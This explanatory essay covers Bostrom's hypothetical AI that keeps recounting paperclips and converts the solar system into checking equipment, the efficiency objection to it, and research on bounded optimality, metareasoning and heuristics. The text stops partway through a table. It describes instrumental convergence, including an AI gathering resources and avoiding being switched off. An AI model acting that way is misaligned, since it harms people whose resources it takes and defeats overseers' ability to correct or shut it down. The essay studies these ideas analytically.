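# Perfect prediction, heuristics and the risks of highly capable AI

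## What would it mean for an AI to over-commit to perfect prediction?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system over-commits to perfect prediction if it keeps using time, energy and materials to become slightly more certain that it has reached its goal, long after the extra certainty has stopped mattering to anyone else. This failure is hypothetical, but some classic arguments about the dangers of advanced AI rest on cases like it. Critics answer that thinking and measuring use resources, so a capable system would take shortcuts and stop at a good answer. The dispute is partly about decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and partly about how present-day AI systems behave.

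### The paperclip count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that far exceed human intellectual ability. He imagines a very powerful AI given a modest order to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them and stops, since an extra paperclip would spoil the result. But its sensors or memory could be wrong, so it counts the paperclips again and checks each one twice against the specification. It then builds more computers to help it find any mistake it has overlooked. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers*, follow the story to its end, where the AI has converted the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips more accurately. The AI has pursued its goal single-mindedly throughout, and they stress that it has not malfunctioned at any point.

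The number of paperclips ordered hardly matters. Bostrom's earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), uses 32, and *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 instalment of an online reading group on his book, uses ten. Allowing a range does not help by itself either. If the order is for any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, another example in Bostrom's book, the AI still cannot be completely sure that its total falls inside the range.

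### The terms of the argument

The AI keeps trying to improve a prediction, which here means any estimate of how likely something is when the agent cannot simply see the answer. The estimate can be about the future, as when a commuter gives her train a nine-in-ten chance of arriving before nine, or about the past, as when an AI estimates how likely it is that its last count was right.

Expected utility connects predictions to choices. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, and someone minds getting soaked ten times as much as carrying an umbrella. If carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1 unit, leaving it at home has an expected loss of 3 units (30 per cent of 10), so he takes the umbrella.

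A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility by its own estimate. A driver who cares only about arriving early behaves like a maximiser if she switches to whichever route her navigation app rates fastest, even to save four seconds. The app may be wrong about the traffic, but she is still a maximiser because the definition concerns only how she chooses.

A heuristic is a procedure that finds a usable answer with little effort by ignoring information or skipping computation, but doesn't guarantee the best one. For example, shoppers use a heuristic when they join the checkout queue with the fewest people without considering how full the trolleys are.

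The last term, instrumental convergence, is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would use some of the same means to reach them. People saving for a house, a year of travel or a daughter's schooling all want a steady income and good health. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as means that would serve almost any goal. Computers and raw materials aren't part of his counting AI's final goal, for example, but both help it check its count.

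### Why the AI never stops

Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the AI thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it has made an unnoticed mistake. A recount would catch nine mistakes in ten and never raise a false alarm, and the AI could fix any mistake it found. Recounting then adds 0.0009 to the probability of success. If the recount finds nothing, the remaining chance of a mistake is about one in ten thousand, and another recount adds about 0.00009. The gains shrink by a factor of ten each time but never reach zero, so a maximiser will keep recounting if halting adds exactly nothing.

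This result depends on three assumptions. The AI must be a maximiser, so that it takes any improvement, however small. It must never become entirely certain, which is reasonable to assume of an agent that learns about the world through evidence. And checking must have no relevant downside. Bostrom states this last condition in the footnote containing the 32-paperclip version, where he says the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". He adds that it would keep testing only as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

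The story also gives the AI no deadline and no second goal that could compete for the same resources. According to the organiser's notes in *Superintelligence 12*, a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to achieve should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive than pursuing the goal directly. Bostrom himself allows that expansion may also be a poor investment for an agent that has no easy way to gather resources or that faces rivals of similar strength.

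The counting story also assumes that the AI has a fixed and fully specified idea of what a paperclip is. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) asks whether staples would count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at first use. He argues that programmers could not settle every such detail in advance, so an AI with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what the goal meant, and in doing so might come to respect what its designers wanted. He gives this hopeful outcome only about a 30 per cent chance. He also concedes that his argument might not apply to a goal defined by a precise alloy, shape and size, and the counting story requires only a goal of that kind.

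### The efficiency objection

Readers objected within months of the book's publication, in the comments under *Superintelligence 12* on the forum LessWrong. One remarked that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. Another cited the economist Herbert Simon, who observed that people satisfice, meaning they search until an option meets a preset standard and then stop. The same reader gave the example of an investor building a portfolio, who throws out the obvious duds and thinks harder about the rest instead of working out a full range of possible returns for every security on the market. A further comment cited the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who recommends simple rules for messy problems with many unknowns and complex models for well-defined ones.

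A later contributor to the forum developed the argument further, starting with measurement. Every instrument has some error, and reducing it takes better equipment, more energy and more time. Deliberation also takes time and energy, so an agent that reasons well has to account for what its own thinking uses and decide when to stop. If it deliberates too long, even an excellent answer may arrive too late to use. On this view, a capable agent would recognize that a little extra certainty isn't worth large amounts of matter and energy.

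The objection rests on the view that intelligence is the ability to predict well with limited computation. If computation used no resources, intelligence might be just predictive power. Because it always uses some, intelligence also depends on simplification, which reduces the computation needed. Language simplifies in this way. No two cats are alike, yet the word "cat" lets a speaker predict a good deal about an animal she has never met, with almost no mental effort. On this view, human habits of thought, including biases, look like reasonable ways for a brain with a limited energy supply to save energy.

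One commenter in the 2014 discussion disputed the comparison with people, arguing that natural selection had left human minds messy and overcomplicated. A designer who built a mind from scratch, and understood what they were doing, could give it a single utility function and have it work well. If so, we can infer little about what a machine must do from the fact that people satisfice.

Bostrom already accepts much of what the objectors say about the resources intelligence requires. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general, which is broader than prediction. He grants that an agent may prefer less knowledge and less intelligence when acquiring or running them takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. He also thinks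 an agent can save itself the effort of resolving inconsistencies in its beliefs, as long as it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit them.

The real disagreement is over whose interests determine whether more checking is worthwhile. The owner of the paperclip factory would resent the electricity bill because she has other uses for the money. The AI in the story has already made its paperclips, and its utility function places no value on what else the energy might do, so it gains nothing by saving energy. Checking has a downside for the AI only if it has another goal to serve, if further checking might damage the paperclips, or if people might notice the expansion and shut it down. Given numbers for these downsides, one can calculate when to stop checking. Whether a real system would face them depends on its goals and surroundings, not just on the fact that computation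 uses energy.

### Accuracy, effort and ambition

People who call an AI system "imperfect" or "bounded" may mean that its beliefs have limited accuracy, that it puts limited effort into searching for a good action, or that its goal has limited ambition. A system can have any one of these limits without the others.

Accuracy is limited when beliefs don't match the facts, but inaccurate beliefs need not make someone lazy or modest. A treasure hunter with a bad map may still dig for forty years and want every coin on the island.

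An agent's effort is limited when it stops searching before it has examined all its options. A chess player with a minute left on the clock knows the rules, sees the whole board and wants to win as much as ever, but she considers only three or four moves before playing one. Searching less gives her a rougher idea of which move is best, though someone who has memorised the right answer can be accurate without searching at all.

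An agent with limited ambition gains nothing from results beyond a certain point. A man who wants one cup of tea gets no benefit from a second, but he may still go back to the kitchen again and again to check that he switched off the kettle.

Bostrom's counting AI is like the man with the kettle. Its goal is only a million paperclips, but there is no limit to the effort it will spend on that goal. Its slightly imperfect accuracy makes matters worse, because the remaining doubt keeps it counting. An AI that could reach complete certainty would stop. Showing that real systems predict imperfectly therefore does not by itself make the scenario less likely.

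AI safety researchers have tried to describe the missing limit on effort directly. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a wiki-style site about AI safety, describes an AI that is told to paint one car pink, does so and stops, with no drive to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* considers a larger job, painting every car on Earth pink. One result a user would not want is an AI that paints everything pink in case it might be a car. The goal has an end, because the number of cars is finite, but the AI would do damage by trying to be certain it had painted them all.

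The efficiency objection is mainly about effort. It also concerns accuracy, since an agent that puts less effort into prediction must accept some errors. But accepting the objection doesn't make an agent less ambitious. A company that cuts its research budget and relies on rules of thumb may still intend to take over the whole market.

### Three claims to test

As a reply to the arguments about AI risk, the objection runs together three claims that need different kinds of evidence.

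The first is that efficiency makes capable systems heuristic. Computation uses resources, so any system has a reason to skip some of it. But a more capable system may also have faster hardware and better algorithms, so each further check could use fewer resources and the pressure could ease as capability grows. Observing that a system is not a maximiser also would not show that efficiency was the cause. Salib and Goldstein wrote in May 2025 that large language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind", and found it hard to imagine one neurotically recounting a pile of paperclips. They offered this as a general impression, without an experiment. Their explanation was that the models are trained to imitate human text, and it did not involve efficiency. They also warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, which have a second phase of training that optimises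 long chains of reasoning for correct answers, might return to less human behaviour.

Whether heuristic systems are easier to predict is a separate question, with plausible arguments on both sides. Anyone who knows that a shopper always joins the shortest queue can predict where she will stand without knowing anything else about her. An observer who knows a maximiser's goal can often predict the outcome but not the route to it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with different goals will tend to seek some of the same means. He expects inferences from this thesis to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals. A system that relies on shortcuts might overlook those means, and an observer who expected it to seek them would then guess wrong. Bostrom also cautions that the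 thesis lets us predict which means an agent will seek, but not its particular actions.

The most important claim for AI risk is that heuristic reasoning weakens the instrumental-convergence argument. If only a perfect maximiser would gather resources without limit, then systems that settle for good enough might leave most of the world alone. But "keep something in reserve" and "avoid being switched off" are themselves heuristics that serve many goals, and an agent could follow them with little calculation. Salib and Goldstein doubt the paperclip story but do not conclude that human-like AI would be safe. They note that humans are not paperclip maximisers, yet competition over scarce resources still drives people to everything from petty crime to global war.

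## When is it rational to stop computing?

The claim that efficiency makes capable systems rely on heuristics can be stated exactly. From the late 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists studied how an agent should choose when thinking takes time and energy. They concluded that such an agent should usually stop thinking before it is certain, which supports part of the efficiency objection. But when it should stop depends on what it loses by continuing.

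### Four standards of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes four standards that an intelligent system might meet: perfect rationality, calculative rationality, metalevel rationality and bounded optimality.

At every moment, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. It has to work out the best action instantly, though it doesn't have to know everything. No real machine can do this except in trivial problems, because computing the best action takes time.

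Calculative rationality drops the requirement to decide quickly. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started deliberating. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. If it has three minutes for a move, it could still be calculating after many times the present age of the universe. It would lose every tournament game on time because its search ignores the clock.

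For each decision, a metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations to perform and action to take, given that computing takes time. Reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop is called metareasoning. The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed much the same standard, which he called "type II" rationality. A type II rational agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. A type II chess player with a time limit examines exactly those lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find before the limit. But working out which lines to examine may be harder than choosing a move.

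Bounded optimality applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

best program = the program *l*, among all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on machine *M* in the environments *E* that the agent may face. Russell and Subramanian imagine a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. Only a finite number of programs fit into it, so at least one must have the highest expected score in tournament chess, even though it will play some weak moves. Some program therefore always meets the standard, even if nobody knows which one.

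Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, wanted a theory of choice to include the simplifications that people deliberately make to bring a problem within their computing capacity (*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, 1955). Satisficing is one such simplification, and its preset standard is called the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian think this work describes many real decision-makers well, but they object that it never became a general account of how to design a limited agent.

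### The value of one more step

Metareasoning needs a way to decide whether the next step of thought is worth taking. The value of computation provides one:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the step − value of the best action now − cost of the step

A step of thought has value only if it might lead to a different action. In the earlier example, a man faces a 30 per cent chance of rain and carries his umbrella, at a loss of 1 unit. A perfect forecast would let him leave it at home on dry days, which would reduce his expected loss to 0.3. The forecast is therefore worth 0.7, and he should look at it if looking adds a loss of less than that. A poor forecast that could at best lower the chance of rain to 20 per cent would be worth nothing to him, because he would still take the umbrella.

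Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968. In that year a researcher named Matheson applied the existing theory of the value of information to computation, and Good independently suggested controlling a chess program's search in the same way. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, used it for urgent medical decisions, where more computing gives a better diagnosis but the patient gets worse in the meantime. In his simplest case, the quality of the decision after time *t* is 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, and each unit of delay costs *C*. The computer should stop when the gain from another moment equals the loss from it, which happens at

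*t* = ln(*k*/*C*) / *k*

Each time *C* halves, the best stopping time gets later by the same amount. It is therefore rational to think for longer when delay is less harmful, but thinking time increases only slowly as *C* falls.

Looking only one step ahead can make an agent stop computing too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One computer simulation may not be enough to convince her that a city is safe, though two or three might be. If she values each simulation as if it were the last, she will run none. Hay and colleagues prove that this one-step rule never continues when the ideal policy would stop, so it can only err by stopping too early. The full value of computation avoids this error by considering a step together with the best steps that could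 follow it.

### A worked example: checking a count

Suppose an AI has finished a count that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Each check catches 90 per cent of errors, independently of earlier checks, and never raises a false alarm. The AI corrects any error it finds.

The first check adds 0.009 to the probability of success. As long as no check finds an error, each later check adds about a tenth as much as the one before, so in this case the AI can decide correctly whether to continue by considering only the next check. It should continue as long as the benefit of that check outweighs the resources it uses.

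If each check subtracts 0.0001 from the AI's expected payoff, the AI stops after two checks. If each subtracts 10<sup>−12</sup>, it stops after ten, because the tenth check adds about 9 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and an eleventh would add only 9 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. If checks subtract nothing, it never stops. The table gives the results when no check finds an error.

| Cost of one check | Checks before stopping | Remaining chance of error | Total cost |
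|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 6 | about 1 in 100 million | 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 10 | about 1 in a trillion | 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| 0 | never stops | keeps falling | 0 |

These numbers support the efficiency objection. When the cost of a check falls from 0.0001 to 10<sup>−12</sup>, a factor of 100 million, the AI runs only eight more checks, so its total cost falls. A more capable system with lower computing costs would check more, but it wouldn't necessarily go on to convert the solar system. The same pattern holds for weaker checks, although the AI runs more of them. If each check caught only one error in ten, the AI would run 22 checks at a cost of 0.0001 and 197 at a cost of 10<sup>−12</sup>.

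Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the counting example, perfect information is worth 0.01 because it would remove the 1 per cent chance of failure. If each check costs 0.0001, the limit is 100 checks, far more than the two that the AI runs. If checks cost nothing, the result sets no limit.

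The limit applies to the average, so a particular run can be longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. If each simulation subtracts only a small amount from the agent's reward, the agent should keep simulating the uncertain option until successes or failures are clearly ahead. The two counts may keep returning to a tie, so no fixed number of simulations is always enough, although the chance of a very long run is tiny. Other problems have a fixed maximum. If one option has a known chance of success and the other could have any chance from 0 to 1, all equally likely, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where *c* is the amount each simulation subtracts from the reward. When *c* is 0.001, the maximum is 247.

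### When the checks share a fault

Independent checks are hard to get. Suppose every check uses the same sensor, which detects nine in ten possible errors and always misses the rest. The first check is still worth 0.009. If it finds nothing, any remaining error must be one the sensor can't detect, so a second check is worth zero. The AI therefore has no reason to run a second check, even if doing so would use no resources.

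The remaining chance of error is about one in a thousand, but a different instrument could reduce it. A new sensor that caught 90 per cent of the errors the old one missed would be worth about 0.0009, as much as the second check in the original example. The AI should build one if doing so uses resources worth less than that. When measurements share a fault, the AI has less reason to repeat them but more reason to acquire new equipment. In Bostrom's story, too, the AI builds more computers to look for mistakes it has overlooked.

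The AI may also not realise that its checks share a fault. If each check costs 10<sup>−12</sup> and the AI believes the checks are independent, it will run ten, which would be the right number if they were, and conclude that the chance of an error is one in a trillion. The true chance is one in a thousand, a billion times higher, so the AI's decision to stop checking doesn't show that its answer is reliable.

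### What counts as a cost

These calculations measure what the agent gives up according to its own utility function, not how much electricity it uses. Bostrom's counting AI places no value on other uses of the energy, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Efficiency restrains an agent only if it could use the same resources for something else it values.

An AI with a single goal can still run short of resources. Energy it uses on a recount is not available for a better sensor, so it has a reason to choose the checks that reduce its doubt the most per unit of energy. But the alternative to one check is another check, so the AI has no reason to leave any energy unused. An efficient AI of this kind could consume as much as a wasteful one and become more certain.

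Even with a positive cost, an AI may also use more resources than people would expect before it stops. The table measures cost in units of the AI's utility, so a cost that is tiny to the AI may be large to people. Suppose that each check uses up a power station, and that the AI values everything else it could do with a power station at 10<sup>−12</sup>. It would run ten checks and use up ten power stations. This is much better than never stopping, but it would still be a serious loss to the people who relied on the electricity.

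Deducting the same amount of utility for every check is also a simplification. Russell and Subramanian point out that utilities have a finite range, so no agent can keep losing a fixed amount forever. At 0.0001 per check, 10,000 checks would cancel out the value of success. They regard a fixed deduction as a useful approximation for short periods. Over longer periods the deduction could grow, for example because the agent has to take resources from rivals who defend them, and the agent would then stop sooner.

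Designers can build a cost into the problem, but it influences the program only through their choice of which program to use. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the utility function belongs to the designer who sets the task, and the program need not represent it. A designer who counts electricity when comparing programs will tend to choose one that saves electricity, while a designer who counts only correct answers may choose one that uses all the electricity available.

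### Who decides how long to think?

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. An agent that tries to decide exactly how long to think must also decide how long to spend on that decision, then how long to spend deciding that, and so on without end.

Horvitz calls this "analytic regress" and thought it mattered mainly to people looking for provably optimal solutions. He wanted better decisions, and he expected a single layer of quick metareasoning to bring most of the benefit. His formula subtracts the time spent on metareasoning from the time left for the problem, so it penalizes metareasoning that takes too long. He also suggested that engineers could work out stopping rules in advance, so that the machine would only have to detect a few features of a problem and apply the right rule.

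Callaway and colleagues had a computer learn such a rule. They observed that one more step of thought, followed by the best possible continuation, is usually worth more than that step alone but less than perfect information. Their method estimates the value of that step and its continuation as a weighted mixture of the other two values, minus a penalty for computing. It finds good weights by trial and error on simulated problems.

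In one test, the program had to make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a share price would rise. It could deliberate for up to 29 steps, each of which gave it one piece of unreliable evidence but carried a penalty. Across the penalties tested, the learned rule scored at most 5.19 per cent below the best possible policy. Where the best policy took more than one step, the learned rule scored 20.3 per cent higher on average than the one-step rule. In another test, the program chose from two to five options. The learned rule scored 0.6535 on average, the best possible policy scored 0.6596, and a policy of always deliberating as long as possible scored 0.20.

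The researchers chose small artificial problems so that they could calculate the ideal policy and compare the learned rule with it. In these problems, a rule that needs little computation could come close to the ideal, and too much deliberation could be very wasteful. The results don't show how well a learned rule would do in an open-ended task, where nobody can calculate the ideal.

Russell and Subramanian deal with the regress by optimising programs rather than single decisions. A designer compares programs by how well they perform across all the situations in which they will run, including the effects of every delay. If a program spends too long on metareasoning, its answers arrive late and its score falls, so a program that does no metareasoning may score highest. The machine simply runs whichever program she picks and never has to work out whether a particular decision deserves more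 thought. The designer still has to find a good program, which may be very difficult, but she can do most of that work before the machine starts.

They demonstrate this with a simulated machine that reads postcodes on letters. It has 40 neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognise patterns, and the slower networks are more accurate. If the next letter's arrival time is known, the best program is the most accurate network that can finish before then. If each second of computing instead takes a fixed amount off the score, the best program is the network with the highest accuracy after that deduction. On their accuracy curve, a network that takes three seconds is right about 93 per cent of the time and one that takes six seconds is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the deduction per second is 5 per cent of the value of a correctly sorted letter, the three-second network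 is the better choice. The best program is then a heuristic, because it gives up accuracy that the hardware could deliver.

When letters arrive at unpredictable times, a sequence of networks can be better than any single network. The machine runs a fast network first to have an answer ready, then tries slower ones for as long as it can. At around six letters a minute, the best sequence performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Efficiency pressure can therefore produce systems full of shortcuts, as the objection claims. But Russell and Subramanian could prove that their programs were optimal only because the machine and its task were so simple, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with more complicated programs.

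### Stopping early without settling

A bounded-optimal agent and a satisficer may both stop early, but only the bounded-optimal agent adjusts its search when the penalty for searching changes. Suppose a satisficer takes over the counting job with a standard of 99.5 per cent certainty. It starts at 99 per cent, reaches about 99.9 per cent after one check that finds nothing, and stops. It would do the same whether the penalty per check was 0.0001, 10<sup>−12</sup> or zero. The best program for the job runs two checks at the first penalty and ten at the second, and it never stops if the penalty is zero.

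A bounded-optimal agent is still an optimiser. It accepts an imperfect answer only because finding a better one would take more computation than the improvement is worth, and it will switch to the better answer as soon as the computation needed falls far enough. The word "bounded" refers to the programs its machine can run, not to how much the agent tries to achieve.

Optimal programs can contain aspiration levels. Russell and Subramanian describe one that runs longer and longer procedures until the result reaches a certain quality. They derive that level from the quality that the best program for the task would have reached by the time it acted, so the level changes if delay becomes less harmful. An observer who sees a system accept a good-enough answer cannot tell from this alone whether its standard is fixed or depends on the current drawbacks of searching longer. She would have to speed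 up its search, perhaps with faster hardware, and see whether the standard rises. Some safety researchers favour a fixed standard, which is a separate design choice.

### Human shortcuts

Psychologists have used the same mathematics to explain how people think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as

the heuristic *h*, among all those the person's brain can execute, with the highest expected utility of the result − expected cost of time and mental effort

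Thinking longer about one decision leaves less time and attention for later ones. A busy shopper who compares every brand of rice has less time to think about a job offer.

Lieder and Griffiths answer the regress by arguing that people rarely have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already produced good heuristics for most everyday decisions. These processes have limits too, so they expect people to be only approximately resource-rational.

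In a resource-rational analysis, the researcher starts by describing a mental task and its ideal solution. She makes assumptions about which mental operations people can use and how much effort each one takes. From these she derives the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and effort, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, she revises her assumptions and tries again.

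In one case this method led to a heuristic that researchers had not described before. Participants chose between several bets and clicked on boxes to see how much each bet would pay under different outcomes. A computer search found that when stakes were small and one outcome was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was to look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. A follow-up experiment found that people used this strategy in just those conditions. This is better evidence than a model fitted to existing data, because the prediction came before the experiment. It also shows that satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, can be optimal when information takes effort to gather. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2011 proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing is also optimal for some other problems, provided that the threshold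 for "good enough" can adapt.

The theory sometimes implies that very little thought is best. Lieder and Griffiths report a calculation by Vul and colleagues of how many times a person should imagine the result of an action before choosing. If carrying out the action takes no more than three times as long as imagining it, the best number is one. The best number goes up when more is at stake.

Other comparisons are mixed. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time, but only about 55 per cent of their planning steps matched the optimal strategy. When people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they tend to think too much, gathering more evidence than they need to earn the highest reward per second. Psychologists more often say that people think too little.

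Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present their approach as a research method rather than a finished theory of the mind. One weakness of the method is that a researcher who can revise the assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes whenever a prediction fails may eventually make almost any behaviour look optimal. A good fit after several revisions is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction that succeeds the first time.

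Even if human shortcuts were perfectly resource-rational, they would be the best shortcuts for a human brain with human goals. On the website Edge, Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system trying to work out what people want from what they do. It would have to allow for their limits, because people may badly want a cure for cancer even though they haven't found one. People interpreting an AI's behavior need to take similar care, because an AI has different hardware and may have different goals, so it faces different trade-offs when deciding how long to think.

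## How much can better prediction gain?

How long an agent should keep computing depends on how quickly the gains shrink. The counting AI was checking a fact that stayed the same. Forecasts are often harder to improve, because small measurement errors can grow over time and extra information sometimes makes a prediction worse.

### Errors that double

In a chaotic system such as the weather, two almost identical starting points lead to very different outcomes. A small error in today's measurements grows by about the same factor in each period, until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average.

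If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

useful days = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(largest tolerable error / error in the first measurement)

Suppose errors double every two days and the initial measurement error is 1,000 times smaller than the largest tolerable error. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Making the measurement another 1,000 times more precise adds only about 20 more days. A one-year forecast would require an initial error about 10<sup>55</sup> times smaller than the largest tolerable error. A faster computer can't supply the missing information about the starting state.

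Real forecasters have other problems too. Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that they have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. Their models are also imperfect, and they have limited time to run them.

The 20-day calculation assumes that the forecaster measures once and then waits. If she measures again tomorrow, her error is small again. The calculation also concerns details, such as whether it will rain on a particular afternoon, whereas anyone can predict years ahead that July in London will be warmer than January. Some questions involve no chaos. A pile of paperclips doesn't change while Bostrom's AI counts it, so chaos gives the AI no reason to stop counting.

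### How close are people to the limit?

Some critics of the AI risk argument conclude from limits like these that extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point. Sotala replies that even if prediction has a limit, it may be far above what people can do. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn from few observations which actions will best serve one's goals, and looks for evidence in research on human experts.

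Experts rarely compare all their options. Sotala retells the psychologist Gary Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small kitchen fire and strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He had quickly compared what he saw with the fires he remembered, and this worked even though he didn't know what the danger was.

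People develop such intuitions only where the world has stable patterns and gives quick, clear feedback. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but intelligence analysts may never find out.

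Sotala's main evidence that people can do better comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events whose best participants became known as superforecasters. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5, superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year and other participants scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

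If longer forecasts always required exponentially more thought, superforecasters should have needed far more thought to look three times as far ahead. Sotala doubts that they did, because some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions. He expects AI to do better still, since it could follow several lines of research at once and consider more than the about three causal factors that people's mental simulations tend to include.

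This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well below the limit, but it doesn't show how far below it the superforecasters were. Even for geopolitical questions, accuracy fell towards chance for events three to five years away.

### Can an agent improve its own predictions?

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI could not make itself much better at prediction merely by rewriting its own program. He starts from Bostrom's model of how machine intelligence might grow:

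rate of growth in intelligence = effort put into improvement / resistance to improvement

If a system supplies some of the effort itself and the resistance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observes that resistance might rise instead, for example because the system finds the easy improvements first. If effort and resistance both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate, with no explosion.

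He then asks how much resistance an agent would meet when improving its predictions. He models prediction with Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*:

P(*H* | *D*) = P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*D*)

The agent could calculate this more accurately until the result is exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could also start from a better prior, P(*H*), the probability it gives the hypothesis before seeing any data. But Benthall argues that it can't choose a better prior intelligently, because any good reason to change its beliefs would have to come from data. Better data would help, and he sets no upper limit on that improvement, but the agent has to interact with the world to get that data.

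A ceiling on accuracy or speed is little use for judging how much a system could improve unless we know how far below it the system starts. A program that runs at a millionth of its hardware's potential speed could become a million times faster before reaching the limit. Benthall's claim about priors also depends on a strict definition. If an agent changed the structure of its model after seeing which structures had worked on other problems, Benthall would have to count that as learning from data, even though the agent might already have all the data it needed.

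Benthall's argument also applies only to an agent that works on itself in isolation. He concludes that an agent seeking better predictions would first need faster hardware and better data. Bostrom expects agents with many different goals to acquire resources such as computers and sensors. If Benthall is right, an agent that wants better predictions has more reason to expand into the world, though search could become harder and slow it down. Benthall says his case against an intelligence explosion isn't decisive, and he recommends paying more attention to policy on data access and storage.

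### When ignoring information helps

More data improves a prediction only if the agent uses it well. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues found that simple rules that ignore most of the available information can predict better than methods that use all of it. They call this a "less-is-more" effect. In their broader theory, ecological rationality, a heuristic's quality depends on how well it fits the environment in which someone uses it.

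Their best-known rule, take-the-best, is a way to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities is larger. Someone using it ranks the available cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer in the past, and starts with the best. If that cue is having a team in the top football division, and only one city has such a team, she picks that city and ignores the other cues. If both have one, she moves on to the next cue.

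*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1999) compared this rule with tallying and multiple regression on 20 real data sets, covering questions such as which of two high schools has the higher drop-out rate. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally, while multiple regression estimates a separate weight for each cue. Each method learned from half of the cases and made predictions about the other half.

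| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct when fitting known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. The differences on new cases were small, and the researchers had reduced every cue to yes or no, which removed detail that regression might have used. Still, take-the-best predicted them at least as well with less than a third of the cues.

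Prediction error has two avoidable parts, bias and variance. Bias is a consistent mistake, such as leaving out something that matters. Variance is error from fitting chance features of a particular sample, so a different sample would have produced a different prediction. Ignoring cues adds bias but reduces variance.

Suppose the correct weight for a cue is 1. One person ignores the cue, giving it a weight of 0, so her squared error is always 1. A second person estimates the weight from *n* examples. His estimate is right on average but varies between samples, with an average squared error of, say, 4/*n*. A third person makes the same estimate, then shrinks it towards zero by the best fraction for that amount of data.

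| Examples | Error if she ignores the cue | Error with the full estimate | Error with the shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
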